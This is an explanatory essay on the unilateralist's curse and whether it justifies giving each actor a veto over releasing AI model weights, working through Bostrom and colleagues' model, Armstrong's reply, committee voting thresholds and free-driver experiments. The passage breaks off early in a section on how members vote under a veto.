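# The unilateralist's curse as an argument for vetoes over AI model release

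## The unilateralist's curse and the release of AI models

The unilateralist's curse is a problem in group decision-making. It arises when several well-meaning actors can each take some step alone, and each acts on its own estimate of the step's value. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and a single actor with a high enough estimate can take the step for everyone, so the group takes such steps too often. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas named and modelled the problem in an Oxford University working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013). The journal version is *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016).

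Decisions to release AI models seem to fit this pattern. A company that has trained a powerful model can post it online for anyone to copy, even if its rivals object. If the curse applies here, one possible remedy is an asymmetric veto, a rule under which a release needs every member's consent, so any one member can block it. Whether the curse justifies such a strict rule depends on how well its assumptions describe AI developers.

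### Open weights, hosted deployment and scaling up

A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that an algorithm adjusts the weights during training until the model can predict text, and that they then contain much of what the model has learned. When a developer releases open weights, anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter the model. "Open source" means more than open weights, because the developer of an open-weight model may keep its training data and code private.

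Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that open weights let poorer research groups build on models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, let developers adapt models to minority languages, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. They also warn that malicious users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and that nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them.

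In hosted deployment, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and gives users access through an app or a programming interface. The developer can monitor how people use the model, fix faults for everyone at once and withdraw access. There are many options between full secrecy and full openness. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public, because other people can then copy and modify the model out of the developer's sight.

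The Chinese company Moonshot AI has crossed that boundary several times, including with two models in the second half of 2026. It introduced Kimi K3 as a hosted service in mid-July. Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* that the company published the weights on 27 July. In October it offered an upgraded model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its own apps first. The weights were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, by 5 November, when TechNode published *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

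Moonshot also decided how dangerous the published version would be. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before the open release. On its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the earlier K3 33.3%. Moonshot thus gave up some capability to reduce the risk, but still published a model far better at hacking than its last one. Another company might have judged the risk differently. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank CFG, the decision to release open weights generally rests solely on each developer's judgement, with no shared standards to guide it.

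Scaling up means training a new model with much more computing power than earlier models used. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 125-fold every three years. Developers run more chips in parallel, train for longer and buy better processors. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, so only very well-funded actors can scale up. A company can do this without releasing anything, so a rule that covers only release would not prevent it from scaling up.

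### One optimist is enough

Bostrom and colleagues introduce the curse with an imaginary case in which twenty technologically advanced nations can each cool the earth by spraying sulphate aerosols into the atmosphere. Each nation considers separately whether to do it. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits of lower temperatures exceed the costs and goes ahead. The planet's average temperature falls by almost one degree despite the nineteen refusals.

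Their clearest real case is a smaller one, the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had virtually no wild rabbits, though many people were in a position to bring some in. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly thinking that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied, became the country's most reviled pest and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin's decision was enough to cause this, however many other landowners may have considered importing rabbits and decided against it.

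A third case is closer to AI release because it involved publication. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by shutting the public out of nuclear policy, and that ending it was worth the help their article might give to countries without the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong. A lone optimist is sometimes right, so the majority's disagreement does not settle who had the better estimate. The curse is a claim about how often groups in this position will go wrong over many such decisions.

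The unilateralist's curse is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions. When several bidders compete for an object of uncertain value, the one with the highest estimate usually wins. If the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, and the winner overpays. The problem gets worse as more bidders join. Experiments have found a similar mistake outside auctions. In a buyer-and-seller game that Holt and Sherman ran in 1994, the buyer had to make an offer without knowing what the object was worth. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports that buyers offered 3.78 on average, while fully rational buyers would have offered about 3.00. In a version designed to tempt buyers into offering too little, they offered 0.74 on average, compared with a rational offer of 1.00. So people can fail to consider what it would imply if their offer were accepted, and can offer too much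 or too little as a result.

The winner's curse harms the bidder, who wants the object for itself and overpays, but not the losing bidders. A unilateralist is trying to benefit everyone, and a mistake harms everyone. A bidder who has overpaid a few times has a strong reason to learn caution, while someone who has done a little damage to the whole world has a weaker one, because most of the harm fell on other people.

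### The model, step by step

The formal model has N capable actors, meaning companies, states or groups that can each take the step without anyone's help or permission. Let V be the step's true value for the common good, its total benefits minus its total harms. Each actor sees only an estimate, V + d, where d is a random error independent of everyone else's. Let F(x), the cumulative distribution function of the errors, be the probability that an error is no greater than x. Each actor takes the step if its own estimate is above zero.

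Now take a step that does net harm, so that V is negative. An actor wrongly favours the step when its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, that is, when d is greater than −V. This happens with probability 1 − F(−V). The actor rightly holds back with probability F(−V). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N actors hold back is F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is whatever remains:

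P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and V is −1, so the step's harm is as large as a typical error. F(1) is about 0.841, so a single actor makes the mistake about 16% of the time. With five actors, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.841 to the fifth power, or about 0.42, so the chance that at least one acts is about 58%. For AI, the mistake is a wrong release, which means releasing or scaling up a model when doing so does net harm. The middle column below gives its probability for V = −1, and the outer columns give it for a milder and a more harmful step.

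| Capable actors | V = −0.5 | V = −1 | V = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | over 99% | 97% | 37% |

In the middle column, the probability that at least one actor makes the mistake rises from about one in six with one actor to about one in two with four and nearly 1 with twenty, although no actor's judgement gets worse. Bostrom and colleagues prove that this probability keeps rising towards 1 as actors join, unless errors have an upper limit and the step is so harmful that even the largest possible error wouldn't lead an actor to take it.

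The severity of the curse depends on how large V is relative to the errors in the actors' judgement. When a step is plainly terrible, even an optimist can usually see it, and five actors run only an 11% risk that one of them will take it. For five actors, the expected harm (the chance of the mistake multiplied by the damage it does) is greatest at around V = −1, where the step is bad by about as much as the actors' judgements typically err. The curse is therefore mainly a concern when the harm is hard to judge. Twenty actors, though, still run a 37% risk of taking a step that any one of them would get wrong only 2% of the time.

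The formula gives a very different result for good steps. If V is +1, the group misses out only when every actor underestimates the step's value enough to reject it, which happens about once in ten thousand times with five actors. Letting many actors choose freely therefore prevents almost all wrong blocks, meaning failures to release or scale up a model when doing so would do net good, but it leads to more wrong releases. If every actor can instead block the step, the arithmetic is the same with the sign reversed, as Bostrom and colleagues note.

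When anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the highest estimate of the action's value. The average of many independent estimates tends to be close to the true value, but the highest tends to exceed it by more as the number of estimates grows. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of five estimates exceeds the true value by about 1.16 on average, and the highest of twenty by about 1.87.

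### Nobody in the model is selfish or biased

The unilateralist's curse can arise without any reckless companies, as long as actors honestly disagree about whether to release a model and each is free to act alone. Every actor in the model of the curse cares only about the common good, and their estimates of a release's value are as likely to be too low as too high. Selfish motives or a general bias toward optimism would also make wrong releases more common, but Bostrom and colleagues treat these as separate problems that could lead even a lone actor astray. They add that a general bias toward pessimism could push the other way, and that it and the curse might happen to cancel out.

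Honest disagreement about open weights extends to the sign of V. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to release the weights of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, since expert-level skill in virology, once public, could let inexpert attackers engineer a catastrophe. The online essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released* estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that open models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. It still judges the benefits to be larger, because open models would reduce bigger risks later on, above all the risk of losing control of AI systems. Both positions rest on an estimate of what is good for everyone. If five companies had such a model, and four agreed with *Superintelligence Strategy* while the fifth agreed with the essay,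 the fifth would release the weights.

The companies also disagree in public. In July 2026, according to *开闭源之争再起* (2026), an account of the dispute between open and closed models by the Chinese business outlet Caixin, OpenAI and Google joined a letter in support of open models led by Jensen Huang, the founder of the chipmaker Nvidia. Anthropic declined to sign. This is weaker evidence of honest disagreement than the two analyses, because a company may sign or refuse for commercial reasons. Both sides agree on the facts about control. Microsoft (2026), in a letter arguing for open weights, grants that the original developer cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The remaining dispute is mostly about how to weigh the consequences.

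### Armstrong's reply

Stuart Armstrong, also at Oxford, replied to the journal article within months. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory, remarking that the argument "has the advantage of being true", but questions how often it matters in practice. He finds it hard to believe that one city would begin a project of global consequence, such as spraying aerosols, over the objections of the rest of the world, even though most cities could afford it and the bare model implies that one almost certainly would. Countries have long experience of settling such matters by negotiation, which continues until the powerful parties accept the result, at least grudgingly. Negotiators also share information and compare their estimates of the benefits. Institutions that developed to solve other coordination problems thus limit the curse as well.

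Armstrong goes further and argues that society often makes use of over-optimism. Suppose a researcher searching by computer for malaria drugs finds a promising molecule, but the search also flags possible side effects. Because many others are running similar searches, the researcher who passes a molecule on may well be the one who overrates it. They should almost certainly pass it on anyway, because many later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Similarly, most entrepreneurs who back an idea that everyone else thinks worthless will fail, but a market economy still gains from their trying.

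In both examples, something later limits the damage, because further trials stop the bad drug and the bad business closes. Armstrong lists three areas where he expects no such protection. The first is tail risk, the small chance of an extreme disaster. Societies prepare badly for events they hardly ever see, and with so little data, different people's models give very different answers, so "the curse bites harder". His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, where scientists relied on safety reviews designed for ordinary experiments. The second is under-regulated areas, such as leaded petrol in the 1920s, when governments had no effective means of catching pollution. The third is new technology, which regulators seldom deal with in advance and which a large company can bring to a great many people at once. Armstrong calls future AI a "simultaneous under-regulated tail risk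 new technology", but he expressly excluded the AI of 2016.

Ten years later, the exception seems at least partly justified. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, documents describing how they plan to manage risk as their models improve. Most such measures were still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some of them law. A safety framework that each company writes and applies for itself may improve that company's estimate of V, but it does not stop the most optimistic company from deciding for the rest. Once a company has released a model's weights openly, nobody else can withdraw them.

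*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, objects more bluntly that in most areas the benefits of unilateral action far exceed the costs. It argues that where caution is warranted, as with weapons technology, the harms are widely understood, and altruists acting alone are at most a minor part of the danger. It concludes that people who want restraint should argue from specific harms rather than general warnings about unilateralism.

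The point about widely understood harms is a good one, and it matches the right-hand column of the table, where errors are small relative to the harm and the curse is weak. But it doesn't apply well to AI models, because careful people disagree about whether releasing even a model with bioweapons skills would be good or bad on balance. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what now counts as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. They suggest that the successes may be easier to remember than the failures. They also suggest that past societies were so deferential to authority that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. If the second explanation is right, whether lifting the curse would help depends on how much deference is left. Bostrom and colleagues think there may now be little or none in science, but they don't measure it.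 This makes the historical objection hard to settle, though it is a fair warning against treating every unilateral act as a mistake.

### The argument for a veto

With the curse in hand, the case for a veto over AI releases runs as follows.

1. Many actors can release a dangerous model, and none of them needs another's help or permission.
2. Their judgements about whether a release would do good err independently of one another.
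3. They have common values: they want the same outcome and differ only in what they know. (Actors with private interests would want different outcomes whatever the facts.)
4. Nobody can undo a release.
5. A wrong release is far worse than a wrong block. In other words the loss ratio, the number of times worse it is, is high.
6. Therefore no actor should release a model unless all of them consent, and the refusal of any one should be enough to stop it.

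Advocates could make the same case about scaling up, though the fourth premise would then need a defence of its own.

The first three premises are the model's assumptions, and its numbers depend on them. The 58% in the table falls to 16% if there is only one capable actor. It also falls to 16% if all five actors make the same error, because together they are then no more likely to go wrong than one actor alone. If the actors have private interests, a refusal may show only that a release would hurt the refuser's business.

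The fourth and fifth premises, irreversibility and a high loss ratio, provide a reason to lean hard against release. The curse arises without them, since it occurs at any loss ratio and, in a milder form, for reversible steps. But without these premises, the curse justifies only some way of stopping the most optimistic actor from deciding alone, and unanimity is just one option. Bostrom and colleagues proposed gentler ones, including shared information, more cautious individual judgement and a majority vote. An advocate of the veto therefore has to defend both the five premises and the move from them to unanimous consent, which the following sections examine in turn.

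## Majority, supermajority or unanimity: how the costs of the two errors set the threshold

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, but they do not conclude that a step should need unanimous consent. Under the principle, anyone acting for the common good where each party can act alone should become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's expected tendency to err. This applies to blocking a step alone as well as taking it alone. A member who blocks a release that everyone else supports, relying only on a private estimate, therefore departs from the principle just as a company does when it publishes weights against everyone else's judgement.

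### Remedies short of a veto

The simplest way to comply is to pool data and reasoning before anyone decides. If the five actors in the earlier table average their estimates, their errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the group's error falls from 1 to 1/√5, or about 0.45. The chance of wrongly releasing a step with V = −1 then drops from 58% to 1.3%, which is also the chance of wrongly blocking a step with V = +1. But full sharing is often not possible, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. The actors may not know of each other, and the information may itself be dangerous to share. People also keep disagreeing after they have seen the same facts.

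Actors can also correct for the curse without talking to each other. One actor's choice to go ahead makes a difference only if all the others hold back, and their holding back is evidence that the step is bad. A careful actor allows for this in advance and acts only if its estimate of the step's value exceeds a threshold well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for steps whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. If four actors all raise their threshold from 0 to 1, the chance of a wrong release at V = −1 falls from 50% to about 9%, while the chance of a wrong block at V = +1 rises from under 0.1% to about 6%. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often do this in practice, because the value of a real step seldom comes as a single number.

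A third approach lets everyone keep their own opinion but not act on it alone ("comply in action, defy in thought"). The group could leave the decision to one arbitrary member, such as the tallest. This removes the curse because one person is as likely to underestimate the value of release as to overestimate it. With the same numbers as before, the tallest member makes a wrong release 16% of the time when V = −1 and a wrong block 16% of the time when V = +1. A majority vote lowers both figures to about 3%, and Bostrom and colleagues find that its payoff comes close to that of a group that knows the true value. If the actors cannot hold a vote, each can imagine one and go ahead only if it expects a majority in favour.

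None of these remedies is a veto. The closest of their examples is a 1974 moratorium, in which a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. The scientists agreed on both the pause and the guidelines by consensus, but they were setting conditions for a whole field, not giving each scientist the power to forbid any later experiment.

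A vote also needs a list of voters, and Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should be on it. The actors capable of taking the step are the easiest to identify. But some parties may lack the capability only because they thought the step was a bad idea and never prepared for it, so a vote among the capable would lean towards going ahead. Millions of people who would bear the consequences may have no vote. An actor that intends to go ahead whatever the result has a weak claim to take part. The 2013 working paper also raises the political concern that helping members of a powerful group to coordinate can be bad for everyone outside it, and gives a cartel of mafia bosses as an example. Regulators might have the same concern about a group of leading AI companies that votes on what its members may sell.

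### Five members and five possible thresholds

If a majority vote works so well, unanimity is justified only when wrongly releasing a model is much worse than wrongly withholding one. An example shows how much worse it must be.

Five members with common values vote on models that are equally likely to be good (V = +1) or harmful (V = −1). Their errors are independent and follow the same bell curve as before, so each member has an 84.1% chance of judging a given model correctly. Each votes yes if their own estimate is above zero, and the group releases the model if at least k members vote yes, where k is the threshold.

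Under majority rule, a harmful model is released only if at least three of the five members misjudge it. The chance of exactly three mistakes is 10 × 0.159³ × 0.841², or 2.8%, because there are ten ways to choose the three members. Four mistakes add 0.27% and five add 0.01%, for a total of 3.1%. The same method gives the rest of the table. The last column shows the range of loss ratios for which each threshold is best.

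| Yes votes needed | Harmful models released | Good models blocked | Best for loss ratios of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone may act) | 58% | 0.01% | 1/4,200 to 1/150 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% | 1/150 to 1/5 |
| 3 (majority) | 3.1% | 3.1% | 1/5 to 5 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% | 5 to 150 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.01% | 58% | 150 to 4,200 |

The bottom row swaps the top row's two error rates. Unanimity almost never lets a harmful model through, but it stops more than half of the good ones.

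The last column follows from Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence. Before the vote, the odds that the model is good are even. A member is 0.841/0.159, or 5.30, times as likely to vote yes on a good model as on a harmful one, so each yes multiplies the odds by 5.30. Each no divides them by the same number. After k yes votes and 5 − k no votes, the odds that the model is good are 5.30 to the power of k − (5 − k), or 2k − 5. Releasing it is worthwhile if these odds exceed the loss ratio:

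(0.841/0.159)^(2k − 5) > loss ratio

Three yes votes out of five give odds of 5.3 to 1 that release is right, four give 149 to 1 and five give 4,194 to 1. If a wrong release is 50 times as bad as a wrong block, a 4–1 vote justifies release but a 3–2 vote doesn't. One dissenter out of five is sufficient reason to stop only if a wrong release is more than 149 times as bad as a wrong block.

With 1,000 harmful models and 1,000 good ones, raising the threshold from four votes to five (the last two rows of the table) prevents about 2.7 wrong releases and causes about 397 more wrong blocks. The change is worthwhile only if each wrong release does at least 149 times as much damage as each wrong block.

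Above a loss ratio of 4,194, even five yes votes leave too much risk, and the group should not release the model at all. Someone who thinks a wrong release is a million times worse than a wrong block should therefore favor a ban over a veto held by five members of this ability, at least until better tests or more judges are available.

Unanimity is only a little worse than a threshold of four votes at a loss ratio of 100, but far better at 1,000. If a wrong block counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss from one good and one harmful proposal at a ratio of 100 is 3.1 under majority rule, 0.46 with a threshold of four and 0.59 under unanimity. At 1,000, the losses are 31, 2.9 and 0.68.

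Uncertainty about the loss ratio gives the advocate a decent argument. For any fixed threshold, the expected loss rises linearly with the ratio, so a group that is unsure of the ratio should use its average rather than its most likely value. Suppose members think there is a 90% chance that the ratio is 20 and a 10% chance that it is 2,000. The average is 218, which is in the range for unanimity, even though they think it very likely that four votes would be enough.

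All these figures are based on the assumption that members vote according to their own judgment. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, show that under a supermajority rule this is rational only if the threshold is the best one. The next section covers what members do when it is not.

### What raises or lowers the bar for unanimity

Economists have studied this type of problem since at least the early 1980s. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) considers people who share an objective but differ in their ability to identify the right action, such as the three department heads who run a firm. *Are qualified majority rules special?* gives the best supermajority as a function of the members' ability, their number and the initial bias towards the status quo. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees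 in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives a general rule that covers several of the earlier results.

The version that is easiest to apply to a veto comes from Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. They imagine an organisation that must accept or reject projects. Let p₁ be the chance that a member approves a good project and p₂ the chance that a member approves a bad one. Let β be the loss ratio multiplied by the initial odds that a project is bad. In a committee of N members, unanimity is best if

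β ≥ (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂) × (p₁/p₂)^(N − 1)

With five members, p₁ = 0.841 and p₂ = 0.159, the right-hand side is 149, as in the example. Sah and Stiglitz assume that some threshold leaves the organisation with a profit, so their formula has no equivalent of the upper limit of 4,194.

The voting threshold depends partly on the initial odds that a model is good. If nine in ten of the models that reach the vote are good, perhaps because developers have tested them first, β is a ninth of the loss ratio, and unanimity requires a loss ratio of about 1,340. If nine in ten are harmful, a ratio of 17 is enough. Two people who agree about how bad a disaster would be could therefore still disagree about the veto, because one of them expects most proposals to be safe.

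The size of the group matters even more. In the Bayesian calculation, the evidence depends on the lead of yes votes over no votes, whatever the size of the group. At a loss ratio of 100, with good and harmful models again equally common, a lead of three votes is enough: 3–0 in a group of three, 4–1 in a group of five, 6–3 in a group of nine and 12–9 in a group of 21. The required share falls from 100% to 57%, so giving every member a veto makes sense in a group of three but not in a group of 21. Sah and Stiglitz show more generally that when members are equally prone to both kinds of error, each new member raises the best threshold by about half a vote, so the best rule gets closer to a simple majority as the committee grows.

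Enlarging the group can also reduce both errors. With 21 independent members and a threshold of 12, the group releases about 0.002% of harmful models and blocks about 0.07% of good ones. Both rates are lower than for five members who must all agree. Requiring all 21 to agree would block 97% of good models. An institution that fears wrong releases might therefore do better to recruit more judges than to give each existing judge a veto. This depends on the judges making independent errors, which they may not do if they all read the same safety evaluation.

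Poorer judgement justifies a veto at a lower loss ratio, but it also lowers the ratio above which the group should release nothing. If the five members are right only 70% of the time, unanimity is best for loss ratios from 13 to 69. If they are right 60% of the time, the range is 3.4 to 7.6. Both limits fall because a 4–1 vote, and even a 5–0 vote, is weaker evidence when the members are less reliable.

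The calculation so far assumes that members are as likely to reject a good model as to approve a harmful one. Sah and Stiglitz show that the threshold should be above a majority if β is greater than 1 and members are more prone to approve bad projects than to reject good ones. Suppose five lenient members each approve 95% of good models and 40% of harmful ones. The formula then puts the bar for unanimity at only 2.7, because a refusal from someone who almost never refuses a good model is strong evidence of harm. If the members are strict, and each approves 60% of good models and 5% of harmful ones, the bar rises to about 8,700.

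This is probably the best argument for a veto among members with common values. It requires voters who lean towards yes, but not an enormous loss ratio. A vote confined to capable actors may produce such voters, since they are the ones who thought the capability worth building. Unanimity among the lenient five would block 23% of good models, compared with 58% in the first example. It would release 1% of harmful models, compared with 32% under a majority of the same five. An advocate who argued this way would need evidence that AI developers lean towards yes when they judge each other's models, not just a general suspicion that companies like their own products.

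Sah and Stiglitz also compare committees with polyarchies and hierarchies. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one member approves it, which is the situation that produces the curse. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at each level in turn, and the first refusal ends it. A hierarchy accepts the same projects as a unanimous committee would, but it can spend less on evaluation because nobody examines a project that a lower level has already rejected. In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, they found that polyarchies accept a larger proportion of bad projects and hierarchies reject a larger proportion of good ones. A veto over AI model release could therefore take the form of a series of separate licences, each of which the developer must obtain. This would lead to the same decisions as a unanimous vote, including the same errors.

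### When members want different things

Everything above assumes common values. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2015) instead studies members who know the same facts but have private interests. His members are also countries that can each cool the planet alone, but they want different amounts of cooling. He calls the country that wants the most cooling a free driver, because it can set the temperature for everyone. The term contrasts with the free riders economists had long worried about, who leave others to pay for something useful.

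In his model, member i has a preferred level of cooling, xᵢ, and the actual level is y. The member's loss is

- λ(y − xᵢ) if y is higher than xᵢ, so that the world overdoes the cooling
- (1 − λ)(xᵢ − y) if y is lower than xᵢ, so that the world underdoes it

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, the same for every member. Each unit too much hurts a member λ/(1 − λ) times as much as each unit too little, and this ratio corresponds to the loss ratio. If λ is 3/4, each unit too much hurts three times as much.

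With no rules, members who want more cooling keep adding it and nobody can remove it, so the level ends up at the highest xᵢ. The free driver gets the level they want, and everyone else gets more than they want. The unilateralist's curse differs in that the outcome depends on who has the highest estimate of the action's value, rather than on who wants the most.

Weitzman's answer is an asymmetric voting rule in which raising the level requires a share λ of the votes and lowering it requires a share 1 − λ. By his Theorem 1, a level minimises the members' total loss if and only if no other level can beat it under this rule. If λ is 1/2, overdoing and underdoing are equally bad, and the theorem reduces to the familiar result that majority voting gives the member in the middle their preferred level.

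The reasoning behind the theorem is short. Suppose a share F of members already have as much cooling as they want, or more. A small increase costs each of them λ per unit and gives each of the others 1 − λ. The total loss per member therefore changes by

λF − (1 − λ)(1 − F) = F − (1 − λ)

which is negative, an improvement, as long as F is below 1 − λ. The level should therefore rise until the share who want still more has fallen to λ or less. At that point, a proposal to go further no longer has enough support. The vote counts exactly the gains and losses that a benevolent planner would add up.

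Weitzman proposes λ = 3/4. An international assembly, with votes in proportion to population, would need three quarters of the votes to increase the cooling but only one quarter to reduce it. He calls the figure somewhat arbitrary. A more cautious person might choose 4/5 and a less cautious one 2/3. Ideally, countries would agree on the number before any of them knew whether it would gain or lose. He also says the scheme is "almost surely" naive, because states have very rarely let an international vote bind them.

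The asymmetric veto is the extreme case of this rule. Among N members with equal votes, everyone must agree to an increase once λ is greater than (N − 1)/N. The share needed for a reduction is then below 1/N, so one member can force it. Unanimity is therefore optimal when the ratio of the loss from overdoing to the loss from underdoing is at least N − 1. (At exactly N − 1, a threshold of N − 1 votes does equally well.) The result also holds for a yes-or-no vote on a release. If one of five members objects, that member loses λ from the release and the other four gain 1 − λ each, so blocking it is better if λ is greater than 4(1 − λ).

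The bar for five members is therefore 4, compared with 149 in the earlier example. The gap widens quickly as the group grows. The common-values column below again assumes that members are right 84% of the time and that models are equally likely to be good or harmful.

| Members | Lowest loss ratio for unanimity, common values | Lowest loss ratio for unanimity, private interests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
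| 3 | 5.3 | 2 |
| 5 | 149 | 4 |
| 10 | about 625,000 | 9 |

The bars differ because a no vote means something different in each model. When members have private interests, a no vote reflects a real loss to one member, and the four supporters' gains don't reduce it. Each additional supporter adds one more gain to set against that loss, so the bar rises by one. When members have common values, a no vote is one member's opinion about a fact that is the same for all five. If the other four disagree, the dissenter is probably mistaken, in which case nobody loses by going ahead. Each additional supporter multiplies the odds that the dissenter is mistaken by 5.3, so the bar is multiplied by 5.3 too.

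An advocate of the veto should not combine the low bar from Weitzman's model with the high loss ratio from arguments about catastrophe. The loss ratio in Weitzman's model compares what an objector loses from overdoing with what a supporter loses from underdoing. A disaster that also killed the supporters would be a shared loss, and supporters who saw it coming would vote no. Arguments about such disasters therefore belong in the common-values column, where the bar is higher.

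The private-interests column suits harms that fall unevenly. A country whose hospitals run on outdated software could lose a great deal from an open model that is good at hacking, even if everyone agreed about what the model could do and most other countries gained from it. If it stood to lose more than nine times what each of nine supporters gained, a veto in a group of ten would be right by Weitzman's reckoning. His theorem doesn't identify such cases, though, because it gives all members the same λ, so a veto holder with a trivial objection counts as much as one facing ruin. Weitzman says he has no strong foundation for giving everyone the same loss function and does so because it yields a sharp result. Real members probably have both shared and private concerns, so the relevant bar for five of them may lie anywhere between 4 and 149, depending on how much a typical refusal reflects information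 and how much it reflects interest.

### Free drivers in the laboratory

In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) tested Weitzman's prediction that the most eager member will set the level for everyone. They recruited 144 students in Bologna, who played in teams of two. In the main part of the experiment, six teams formed a group for 15 rounds. Each round, a team received 150 units of play money and chose how much of a shared good to produce, from 0 to 15 units, at a cost of 4 per unit. The ideal group total was 2 for two of the teams, 6 for another two and 10 for the remaining two. Each team lost 10 for every unit the total was above or below its ideal. The instructions did not mention the climate, and the students took home real money.

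The best total for the group was 6, but the teams produced 9.8 on average, almost exactly the free drivers' ideal of 10. The teams that wanted 10 produced 86% of the total and earned about 65% more than the teams that wanted 2. The group earned 82% of its possible maximum. The teams' disagreement came purely from private interests, because everyone knew everyone's payoffs and nobody could be mistaken about the value of the good. The experiment therefore supports Weitzman's account of what happens without rules, but it has no direct bearing on the curse, which requires honest mistakes.

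Abatayo and colleagues did not test a veto in this experiment, but its effect can be calculated from their payoffs. Excess and shortfall were equally costly, so λ was 1/2 and a majority vote would have picked the best total of 6. Under a unanimity rule, the two teams with the lowest ideal would have refused anything above 2, which is as far below the best total as the free drivers' 10 is above it. The group would have earned 91% of the maximum at 2 and 87% at 10, a difference due only to the lower cost of production. If each unit of excess had cost a team three times as much as each unit of shortfall, 2 would have been the best total and unanimity would have been the right rule.

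In a second version, teams could also cancel out each other's production. Theory predicted that they would waste money offsetting each other but reach the best total of 6. The average total was 5.97, but the group hit 6 exactly in only 4.4% of cases. The total was zero or below in about 23% of cases and 15 or above in about 16%. Earnings fell to 34% of the maximum, half of what theory predicted and far less than when nobody could counter the free drivers. The power to stop others thus did more harm than good when each team used it separately, with no procedure for deciding when. Weitzman's rule would give a minority a similar power, but through a vote with a known result.

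Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, repeated and varied the experiment with 192 students at the University of Wyoming. The students played in groups of three, could not communicate, and met new partners in every round. In the basic version, the average total was 10.01, and the best total was again 6. The free drivers produced 6.4 units on average, less than the 10 that theory predicts, and the other players, who in theory should have produced nothing, made up the difference.

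One of their variations is closer to the release of an AI model. The group's level was set by the highest amount any one player produced instead of the sum, much as the most open release determines what the public can download. Free drivers in this version produced 9.1 units on average, and the group's level was 9.5. Differences in wealth helped slightly. When players started with unequal amounts of money and production was again summed, the average total was 9.15. None of the versions without the power to cancel came near 6.

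Instead of voting, those who want less could pay the free driver to hold back. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues allowed such payments in a follow-up experiment. The payments had only a modest effect, especially in the larger groups, though in theory they should have worked. Results improved when a structured framework replaced the separate deals between pairs.

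## How members vote when each one holds a veto

The error rates in the previous section are based on each member voting according to their own judgment. Members who care only about the outcome may have reason to vote differently, because a vote matters only if it changes the result. Under a unanimity rule, a no vote changes the result only when everyone else has voted yes, so a member can consider only that case. If four capable colleagues all favour a release, the fifth member's doubts may well be mistaken.

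The same reasoning that gives a pessimist grounds to approve a release under a veto gives an optimist grounds to hold back when any actor can release a model alone. It therefore weakens both the unilateralist's curse and the veto.

### When anyone can release alone

Bostrom and colleagues compare the raised thresholds (0.54 for two actors and 1 for four) to bid shading, in which bidders at an auction offer less to allow for the winner's curse. To calculate such a threshold, an actor must know how many others there are and how widely true values and errors vary. It must also be able to assume that the others err independently and use the same threshold.

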